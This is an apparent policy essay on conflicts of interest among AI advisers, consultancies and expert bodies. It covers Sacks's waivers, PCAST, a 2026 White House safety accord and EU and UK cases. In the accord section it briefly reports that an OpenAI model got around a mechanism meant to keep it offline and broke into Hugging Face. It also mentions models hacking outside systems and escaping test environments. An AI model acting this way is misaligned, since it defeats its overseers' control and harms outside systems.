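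Half of each group should earn a flat fee, and half should earn more if their client gets the decision it wants. This would separate the effect of money from the effect of taking a side. Some experts could also learn who their client was only after reading the file, and others could list the weaknesses in their client's case before predicting. Researchers would need roughly 115 people in each group they compared to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect of taking a side, if it were about as large as it was among the auditors and answers varied about as much.

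Researchers cannot give people ten-year careers or shares worth millions of dollars in an experiment. To study how these affect judgement, they could use a long-running survey such as LEAP, the expert panel that forecasts AI's progress and risks, and follow members who take jobs at AI companies. Suppose such members lowered their estimate of a particular harm from 10 to 6 per cent after moving, while similar members who did not move went from 10 to 9 per cent. The move would be associated with an additional fall of 3 percentage points. Some of that could reflect what people learned inside the company, so the survey should ask about a harm that researchers can later measure, such as annual losses from AI-enabled fraud. People may also join a company because they have already begun to worry less, so the survey would need their forecasts from well before they applied for the job.

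## Conflicts of interest among White House AI advisers

A president chooses advisers who already have financial interests, whereas researchers can assign such interests by lottery in an experiment. US law is meant to keep advisers' interests out of their decisions, but it has some large exceptions.

### What the law forbids

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect the official's own finances. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of the official's spouse, minor child, general partner or outside employer, or of a company with which the official is negotiating for a job. Prosecutors do not have to show that the interest changed the decision. A deliberate offence can bring up to five years in prison.

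An official in this position can sell the investment, stay out of the matter (recusal), or get an ethics waiver. Whoever is responsible for the appointment grants the waiver, so a White House adviser gets one from the White House. The person granting it must decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

The ban also applies only to a "particular matter", which has to focus on specific people or an identifiable group. A contract with Nvidia or a rule for AI developers would qualify, but a broad policy affecting many different groups would not. An adviser with AI shares could urge the president to make AI a national priority without a waiver. The law does not apply to the president, and members of Congress and their staff have separate ethics rules.

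Special government employees, temporary officials who may serve up to 130 days in any 365, are subject to section 208 but may keep an outside job and its pay. According to a letter from eight lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2025), the Office of Government Ethics counts any day for which the person is paid or on which they do more than trivial work. But the status depends on how many days the agency expects the person to work. Someone who unexpectedly works longer keeps it for the rest of the year if the agency made its estimate in good faith. Since only the adviser knows about every call and email, the count largely depends on the adviser's own record.

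### What Sacks sold and what he kept

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. He remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. His first waiver, dated 5 March 2025, dealt with cryptocurrency. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted it at length in a letter to the ethics office (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

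Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks personally. Through Craft he kept hard-to-sell stakes in private crypto companies. The waiver let him work on "certain particular matters regarding regulation and policy related to the digital asset industry". The White House accepted that this work could change the value of his stakes, but concluded that the stakes, at less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, were "not so substantial" as to affect his integrity.

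By this reasoning, a rich person can keep a larger conflicting investment than a poor one. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8 per cent is $38 million. The White House could reply that $38 million matters less to a billionaire than $10,000 does to a junior official, which may be true. Warren asked for the total value of Sacks's investments, because his financial disclosure form was not public and outsiders could not check the percentage.

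Sacks also received a waiver for AI. He sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The number of investments is a poor measure of the conflict, because a company can have ties to AI just by adding a chatbot to its accounting software, and one large stake could be worth more than all the others combined.

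Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance, because they allowed Sacks to do things that would normally break the law.

Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. This is some evidence that he did not join the government to get rich, but he still had an interest in the investments he kept. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. That is hard to reconcile with the crypto waiver, which records only that the White House consulted the office and describes the decision as the White House's own. He also would not have needed waivers for investments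 that created no conflict. Warren asked the ethics office what it had advised, and pointed out that Trump had fired its Senate-confirmed director.

### Counting to 130

Before taking the job, Sacks said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Half of a federal working year is about 125 days, just under the 130-day limit for special government employees.

In September 2025 Warren and seven other lawmakers asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked. They calculated that he would have passed the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. They wrote on the 167th business day, when he would have worked only about 84 days if he had kept to his plan. Their calculation was a reason to ask for the list, but it did not show that he had broken the limit.

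The White House said Sacks counted the days he did his government job. But a day in California should also count if he spent much of the morning on calls about AI policy. Six such days in a year, added to the days he had planned to work, would have taken him over 130 days. The lawmakers also cited a report that a White House colleague had said Sacks had "no intention of leaving".

If Sacks worked more days than allowed, it would be a serious violation of the rule that let him keep his job at Craft. But he had the same investments on day 125 as on day 135, so the number of days he worked cannot show whether those investments affected his advice.

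### The order against state AI laws

The decision most often linked to Sacks is a December 2025 executive order in which Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. States had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of which addressed deepfakes or required companies to explain how their systems work. Michigan Public reported that Sacks had proposed the idea for the order several times before and that the White House had shelved it.

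Sacks's persistence probably helped to get the order signed, but that is evidence of his influence, not of the effect of his investments. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the same measure for months. Many people with no AI shares also think that 50 sets of rules would be hard on small companies. An adviser who shared his opinions but owned nothing would probably have recommended the order too. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a strong opponent of the order, said that Sacks's judgement bothered him more than the conflicts did.

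A decision in which an adviser's stated principles conflicted with his investments would provide better evidence. Bannon feared that Sacks and his allies would push for a taxpayer bailout if AI investments collapsed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Sacks was one of the most vocal supporters of a government rescue, and the government then backed $175 billion of deposits. In late 2025 he wrote that there would be no federal bailout for AI, but a few weeks later he warned that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession. If an adviser who opposed bailouts on principle came to support one when his own companies were failing, his investments would be a likely explanation.

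The executive order on state AI laws would have been easier to judge if Sacks had recused himself. If Trump had still signed it, Sacks's critics would have had no reason to blame his portfolio. The waivers let the White House draw on his knowledge of the industry, but they left no way to know what it would have done if his financial interests had not been involved.

### A science council of executives

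Sacks also became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside volunteers who advise the White House. His co-chair is Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first 13 members on 25 March 2026. Twelve are current or former business executives or investors, and the other is John Martinis, a university physicist and Nobel laureate.

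The table uses counts from Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires*, which leave out the chairs.

| Council | Members | University scientists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump, second term (March 2026) | 13 | 1 | 8% |

Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, gives slightly different figures for Trump's first council (eight university scientists among 15 members), but the share is nearly the same. Taylor also found a change in the kind of business people appointed. Earlier presidents mostly chose heads of research and chief technology officers, and only two members of Trump's first council were chief executives. Chief executives have a duty to increase their company's value and are less likely than heads of research to know how a model behaves.

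Some of the executives are scientists by training, including Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and the heads of two nuclear energy companies, all of whom have doctorates from MIT. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, said that councils have always reflected the president's priorities and that this one was about what he expected. If he is right, Trump's policy partly shaped the membership, so the membership cannot fully explain the policy. Trump could still appoint up to 11 more members.

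Eight of the first 13 members lead, own or invest in companies that build AI or supply the equipment for it. They are Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Michael Dell, Lisa Su of AMD, and Marc Andreessen, whose firm lobbied for the order against state laws. Ethics rules are looser for advisory committees. Members who serve as special government employees can get a waiver if the government's need for their services outweighs the conflict. They can also usually advise on matters that affect their whole industry, even if their employer would benefit. This exemption does not cover shares in the employer, which are by far the larger interest for a founder like Zuckerberg.

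In October 2026 a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, asked the council to report on AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The assignment bears directly on these companies, but a report this broad might not count as a particular matter, in which case members could contribute without a waiver.

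The council's work on model control could affect Meta's models and the companies that buy Nvidia's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have nobody among the first 13 members, so their competitors and suppliers would help judge them. Those members also included no biologist to help with biosecurity. These gaps may matter less because staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare the council's reports, though the members still decide what to endorse.

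Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on a White House account, that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton said the meeting set up protocols, committees and the risk study, according to *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026).

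The council's report does not seem to have appeared by early December. Wasinger and Yang (2026) still treated the task force's 120-day review as unfinished in a 3 December opinion article, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*. The task force has until 12 February 2027, counting from its first meeting on 15 October.

Until the report comes out, critics can show that the council looks less independent than its predecessors, but not that its members' interests have changed any advice on AI risk. The staff drafts would be the best evidence of such a change. For example, if the staff recommended requiring companies to report every time a model escapes its test environment, and the council made reporting optional, investigators could ask who requested the change, what reason they gave, and whether Zuckerberg and Huang had stayed out of the discussion.

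### The September accord

Zuckerberg and Huang are also among the six business leaders who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. The others were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. A photograph in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) shows Satya Nadella of Microsoft at the event, but he did not sign.

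*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that the companies agreed to put in place.

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
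3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) still described him as a Trump AI adviser. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

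According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, which had not prevented serious failures. An OpenAI model had got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet, then broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The board committee could be a more useful addition, because an internal team or auditor could take a warning to directors who do not run the company. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

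In early December the White House announced that the companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies have promised to meet these deadlines, but no regulation requires them to.

The companies will hire their own auditors and meet to write the audit standards. Financial audits work this way too, but financial auditors must also satisfy a government regulator. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were somewhat more willing to approve its accounts. The government could ask its own testing centre to repeat some of the auditors' work, though PBS News reported that the centre's independence has also come into question.

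The task force has plans that could strengthen the accord. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on it, and Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late reports. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one that can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency Clayton used to run, approves its rules. An AI version without a supervisor would have much less reason to punish its members.

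So far the accord has set deadlines for the companies to hire auditors, and no auditor is known to have stopped or delayed a release. The companies could show that the accord changed their decisions by publishing who their auditors are, what the auditors asked them to fix, and how long the fixes took. The most convincing evidence would be a model that a company was ready to release but held back because of an audit.

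### Officials who join AI companies

Democrats have conflicts of interest as well. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) argues that companies use the "revolving door" between government and industry to get weak regulation and valuable contracts. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the federal AI Safety Institute under Biden, later joined Anthropic, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Aaron Chatterji, who coordinated White House work on semiconductor subsidies, became OpenAI's chief economist. Republicans make similar moves. Kratsios worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, between his jobs in Trump's two administrations.

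Section 208 requires officials to stay out of matters affecting a company once they start negotiating with it for a job. It does little about officials who only hope for an offer. After officials leave, other rules limit how they may lobby their former colleagues, but they can usually advise their new employer behind the scenes immediately.

The hope of a future job can be enough to affect an official's decisions. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. This effect is easier to measure in patent examiners than in White House advisers, because examiners make thousands of similar decisions, while an adviser may work on one big AI order.

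There is little evidence of this kind about the Biden officials. Kelly's institute announced agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, which gives no sign that it favoured Anthropic, her later employer. Biden's 2023 order also made developers report safety tests on their largest models, a requirement unlikely to please companies that wanted weak rules. If Anthropic wanted strict rules, however, the order could be seen as a favour to it. Since both weak and strict rules can be interpreted as favouritism, the officials' job histories are not enough to show that they favoured a company.

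Hiring may matter more after an official leaves government. A former official knows which office will write a rule, what that office's lawyers worry about and whom to call. Investigators could compare meeting records and draft rules from before and after a company hired someone from the agency. If the company's requests began to succeed more often than those of similar companies, the hire would be a plausible reason.

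### Fellows and think tanks with safety-minded donors

Some advisers have no financial interest in an AI company but depend on a donor with strong opinions about AI. In October 2023 Politico reported on AI policy fellows whom the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Much of the institute's money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker has spent heavily on preventing AI catastrophes.

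Critics feared that Horizon's fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also pointed to financial ties, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic's president was married to a founder of Open Philanthropy. Horizon's defenders replied that the organization does not tell fellows what to think and that fellows work for the offices that host them. An office with no AI specialist may learn a lot from a fellow it does not have to pay.

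AI companies have paid for fellows too. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association said the companies had no part in choosing or placing the fellows. The question of whether a donor's money compromises a fellow applies equally to safety-minded donors and to companies such as Google.

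Section 208 would apply to few of these conflicts. It does not cover congressional staff, and wanting to please a donor is not a financial interest. But a researcher who expects to need another grant from the same donor still has a conflict of interest.

Critics have a stronger case about think tanks, because one with donor funding helped to write an actual policy. The research organisation RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and helped to draft Biden's AI order that year, according to another Politico report. The order's reporting requirements closely matched Open Philanthropy's priorities. RAND said its work was independent of its donors. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

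That still does not show that the grant changed RAND's advice. Open Philanthropy may have funded RAND because RAND's researchers already worried about dangerous AI, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest can happen with industry money. The administration also had other advisers who wanted reports on large models. A donor's influence would be evident if RAND had made a recommendation stricter after the grant without new research to support it, or had withheld a finding because the donor would have disliked it.

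### The charge against Anthropic

Sacks has accused Anthropic of trying to shape AI policy for its own financial benefit, as his critics accuse him of doing. In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of advanced AI, Sacks wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the danger so that governments will pass rules that it can afford to follow and smaller competitors cannot.

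Anthropic has a large stake in AI rules. Its leaked share prospectus, as Basu reported, laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. It also warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning does not establish whether Anthropic's leaders are sincere, because a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to list every serious risk, and calling its product dangerously powerful can also make the product sound valuable.

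Amodei replied that Anthropic supported a national standard for AI and that the company depended on start-ups as customers. He pointed to SB 53, a California law Anthropic had endorsed, which requires the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its heaviest duties. That exemption is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted the law to crush start-ups. The law could still burden some large rivals more than Anthropic, which already published a safety plan.

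The claim about a wave of state laws is weaker, because many of those laws had nothing to do with the catastrophes Anthropic warns about. Sacks also had an interest in the argument, since Craft invests in start-ups that could face state rules. He could still be right about Anthropic, and SB 53 could still be a good law even though Anthropic has an interest in it.

An earlier California bill provides better evidence, because its drafts are public. SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers over poor safety practices before any disaster happened, and would have created a new state office to oversee them. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators asking for changes to both provisions. In August the bill's author, Scott Wiener, removed the planned office and limited penalties mostly to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent. He said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals.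 Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

Anthropic therefore helped to make a bill less strict, the opposite of what Sacks's theory predicts. Other companies had objected to the same provisions, and Wiener may have thought the changes would help the bill survive. To support Sacks's charge, a critic would need to find a draft that became stricter at Anthropic's request, in a way that burdened its competitors and did little for safety.

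## Consultancies and outside contractors in AI policy

White House advisers such as David Sacks work for the government, so conflict-of-interest law applies to them directly. A consultant's duties to a government come mainly from a contract, and the consultant's firm may also work for AI companies or their customers at the same time. Governments also take advice from think tanks and executives who have no contract.

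### Why governments buy advice

In WNYC Studios' *The "Big Con" of the Consulting Industry*, Rosie Collington, a political economist at University College London, describes a consultant as someone a government or business hires to give advice, offer expertise or fill a gap in its staff. Governments are very short of AI specialists because companies pay more.

Governments also buy advice to save time. In July 2024 the AI Office, a new part of the European Commission, had to organise a code of practice for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The rules the code was meant to explain were just 13 months from taking effect. The office chose outside consultants to manage the drafting, according to *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi, 2024).

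Politicians can also use outside advice to protect themselves from criticism. A minister who wants to cut a programme can cite a consultancy's report recommending it, and can blame the consultancy if the cut goes badly. But governments can also have honest reasons to want an outside opinion, since few people would trust a department to audit itself.

One danger is that the adviser knows little more than the client. A firm that is good at installing software in large companies may never have tested an advanced AI model for dangerous capabilities. Another is that the adviser sells AI services or works for companies that the policy will affect.

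### The Big Con

Collington and the economist Mariana Mazzucato think that buying advice also makes governments less capable. Their book *The Big Con* (2023) calls consultancies "advisors, legitimators and outsourcers" and argues that the firms' apparent objectivity is an illusion. In his review of the book for the London School of Economics, Ivan Radanović highlights their question about what happens to an organisation's brain when "someone else is doing the doing".

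When a department hires consultants to review a computer system, the consultants learn how the system works by doing the review, and then they leave. The department's own staff are no better prepared for the next review and may be unable to tell whether the consultants did a good job, so the department hires consultants again. Mazzucato and Collington, in *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, would keep the industry but want consultants to advise openly from the sidelines instead of taking charge and getting paid however well they perform.

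A consultancy could answer that much government work is temporary, and that its staff bring experience from dozens of other clients. Suppose a review costs $440,000, while two permanent specialists who could do it would together cost $400,000 a year. A department that needs one review a year would save a little by hiring the specialists. If it needs one every five years, the specialists would cost $2 million over that period, and the department would have to find them useful work between reviews.

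This is a good argument for hiring consultants for occasional jobs but a weak one for hiring them to test AI models, because Britain's AI Security Institute has tested enough systems to keep permanent staff busy and let them learn from each test. The price comparison also omits Mazzucato and Collington's main worry, that a department that relies on consultants never develops the skill itself.

It is hard to measure how much relying on consultants reduces a department's own expertise. Departments with few skilled staff will naturally hire more consultants, so a correlation between the two would not show that consultants caused the shortage. Researchers could instead compare how well similar departments handle a task after some of them bring it back in-house.

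### Deloitte's report for Australia

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that cited nonexistent works. The report was about the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system that automates penalties for jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their welfare payments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to check the system against the department's policies and rules (DEWR, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025). The contract was worth A$439,000 (about US$290,000).

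Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, found defects in the system and said the framework's rules were hard to trace back to the law, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. But it also cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment, Paoli (2025) reported.

A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, who sent DEWR a list of them. Emails released by the department show that the list included a 2021 book on welfare law attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, which Deloitte had cited with page numbers. Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney identified the errors as "hallucinations", the usual term for things generative AI makes up. The Australian Financial Review published the academics' concerns on 22 August, seven weeks after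 the date on the report. The Department of Finance wrote in a letter that it had discussed the article with Deloitte three days later.

Deloitte admitted that it had used generative AI to help produce the report and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*. The news site Region reported that DEWR posted a new version on 3 October that removed more than a dozen of the errors. Deloitte apologised to the head of the department on 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). The department had to correct the report again in February 2026.

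The report concerned a welfare system, so the case is evidence about quality control, not AI risk. AI may have generated the fake references, but Deloitte staff sent them to the client and department staff published them. Either group could have caught the problem with little effort. If a tenth of a report's references are invented, checking 20 at random gives a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, chance of finding at least one.

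Other mistakes would be much harder to find. An academic can look for a book in a library catalogue, but only someone with access to the welfare system could tell whether Deloitte had missed a defect in that system. A consultancy's report on an unreleased AI model would pose the same difficulty, since it could describe the model wrongly even if all its references were real.

Deloitte also had a stake in AI's reputation, since it had said it would invest $3 billion in generative AI through its 2030 financial year. But carelessness is enough to explain the invented references, which hurt Deloitte's own reputation.

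### Contractors on the EU's code of practice

The consultants on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI worked much more directly on AI regulation. The Commission appointed 13 experts in September 2024 to draft the code, with workshops and plenary sessions to collect comments. It also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the experts.

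In June 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, about the choice of contractors (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone had announced in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to bring Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award the next year. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns a lot of money from generative AI services. The groups did not make the same charge against the think tank.

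The Commission's tender required contractors to have no conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance". The groups argued that a vested commercial interest should be enough to reject a bid. The Ombudsman had already warned the Commission in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market.

The groups criticised the consultancies' commercial ties in late April and said in early June that the Commission had not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission denied the groups' separate claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others did, but that denial does not address the consultancies' ties.

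The facts in the complaint are enough to show a conflict of interest, but whether it mattered depends on what the consultants did. The 13 experts were responsible for the text, so consultants who only booked rooms and sent out drafts could have done little damage. If they sorted or summarised the comments, they could have had considerable influence without writing any of the code.

It is also unclear which way the consultancies' interests would have pushed them. Wavestone might want light rules for its partner Microsoft. But consultancies also profit from complicated rules, because companies pay for help in following them.

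Meta and the US government were openly trying to weaken the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object. If later drafts were weaker, this pressure is a likelier explanation than the contractors, because the complaint about them is based on their business ties and not on any passage they allegedly changed.

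### The British Treasury and the Tony Blair Institute

On 25 February 2026 James Murray, a British Treasury minister, held a meeting about using AI in public services. According to the Guardian's *Treasury Enlists Blair Think Tank to Advise on AI Integration* (2026), the guests included the chair of IBM, executives from AI companies such as Faculty AI, and the head of AI at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, the former prime minister's think tank. Faculty AI is now part of Accenture, which also owns Intellera.

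Murray said the guests would give the government "the hard truths" about its approach to AI and that their advice would inform plans for the next spending review. The campaign group Foxglove objected that technology companies were getting privileged access to decisions about buying their products.

Both could be right. Ministers expected to hear that the government buys AI badly, lacks top specialists and fails to turn trials into large projects. Suppliers have seen such failures first-hand. But a supplier is unlikely to say that a trial failed because the service did not need AI. Hospital managers or benefits staff who had used the product would be better placed to say so.

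The Blair institute's conflict is less direct, because it comes from a donor. The foundation of Larry Ellison, who founded Oracle and sits on President Trump's science council, has given or pledged the institute more than £250 million. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, and stands to gain if governments adopt AI faster, which Blair wants them to do. In September 2026 he warned leaders not to give in to a public "techlash" and argued that slower adoption could make countries poorer (Koopman, 2026, *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*).

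The Guardian's article includes Murray's defence of the meeting but no reply from the institute. Ellison may have funded the institute because he already agreed with it, as Open Philanthropy may have done with RAND. A recommendation that hurt Oracle, such as moving public data to a cheaper rival, would be good evidence of the institute's independence.

The institute's expert was Laura Gilbert, a former senior adviser on AI and data science in Downing Street. Her involvement fits Mazzucato and Collington's argument, as the government was turning to a think tank for knowledge it had once had on its own staff.

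### Von der Leyen's AI envoy

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its envoy for industrial AI. Snabe is a Danish businessman who has chaired the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens since 2018. The post is unpaid and lasts until 31 March 2027, and he is to write a report with recommendations. The Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* says he has expertise "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission".

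Four campaign groups asked the Commission to cancel the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), lists business ties that overlap with much of his mandate. The table compares these ties with what the Commission announced.

| Subject of Snabe's advice | His business tie | The Commission's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| AI in industry | Chairs the supervisory board of Siemens | Does not mention Siemens |
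| AI software | C3.ai board seat, and shares worth over $4 million | Board seat suspended, shares not mentioned |
| Cloud computing | Google Cloud advisory board | Membership suspended |
| Data centres | Board seat and securities in Bloom Energy, which supplies power to them | Not mentioned |
| Chip supply chains | Board of Temasek, an investment fund that holds Nvidia shares | Not mentioned |

Suspending a board seat removes a duty to the company temporarily, but the shares still gain or lose value. Recusal would not work well either, because Snabe would have little left to advise on if he stayed out of everything that affected these companies.

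The Commission said it had assessed Snabe's outside activities before the appointment and found no conflict. A spokesperson promised "very solid, robust, and targeted safeguards" (Eunews, 2026). Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament then asked what the safeguards were and whether the Commission would publish his declaration of interests and its full assessment. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission did not consider his role at Siemens a conflict. Another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that Snabe was "there for the other side", meaning innovation.

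Snabe's mandate does not clearly make that separation between regulation and innovation, because it also includes helping to make innovation fit with EU law. Siemens has lobbied to take sectoral AI, roughly AI in products that already have their own safety rules, out of the AI Act. Snabe may sincerely think this is good policy, and he may be right, but as chairman he also has a duty to Siemens, and the Commission has asked him for advice that could affect the same law.

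The Commission had still not answered the groups' letter when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked it to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). The case now also covers whether the appointment followed the Commission's rules on staff and special advisers, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), published on 12 November. The document lists the issues as conflicts of interest and a lack of openness, which are the complainants' allegations, not findings.

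Complaints about earlier appointments have had some effect. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to deal with concerns about another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. In 2024 von der Leyen had to withdraw a well-paid post for Markus Pieper, a member of her party, after a political backlash.

### What outsiders could check

In all four cases, people outside government did much of the checking.

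| Case | Who raised the problem | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report | An academic and a journalist | The references, but not Deloitte's work on the IT system |
| EU code of practice | Campaign groups | Drafts of the code and the contractors' public business ties |
| Treasury meeting | A campaign group and a newspaper | The guest list, the institute's funding and later spending decisions |
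| Snabe's appointment | Members of parliament and campaign groups | His board seats, some of his shares and, once it is published, his report |

Deloitte's client had the most to examine and the clearest remedy, because it had a written report and could withhold part of the fee. Advice given in a meeting has no footnotes to check. Unless the Treasury publishes what each guest recommended, outsiders cannot compare that advice with what the government later buys.

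Most of what the public knows about Snabe's shares comes from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires directors of US-listed companies to report their holdings. The groups found his shares there. If C3.ai and Bloom Energy had been private European companies, the groups might never have learned what he owned. They would not have needed to search if the declaration that the members of parliament asked for had been published, though experiments on disclosure suggest that readers would still not discount his advice enough.

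His report will be easier to judge than his motives. Engineers with no stake in Siemens, or the EU's scientific panel on AI, could review the evidence for each recommendation. Critics could also compare the recommendations with what Siemens has lobbied for. If he proposes taking industrial products out of the AI Act, the report should show which accidents the existing product rules would prevent and which they would miss.

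## Whether an expert body can be both informed and independent

Checking an AI company's claims about an unreleased model requires people who understand such models, and most of them have worked for the companies that build them. A government that turns away everyone with company ties loses much of the knowledge it needs, but if it hires them, it has to convince the public that they no longer favour their old employers. Testing institutes and expert panels have tried several ways to solve this problem, and the American testing centre has found it especially hard.

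### The American testing centre

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run its testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He lasted four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In another account, from the Washington Post and later recounted by the news site MeriTalk, the government asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

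The accounts disagree about whether Burns ever properly started. They do not really disagree about the reason, because the department never gave one.

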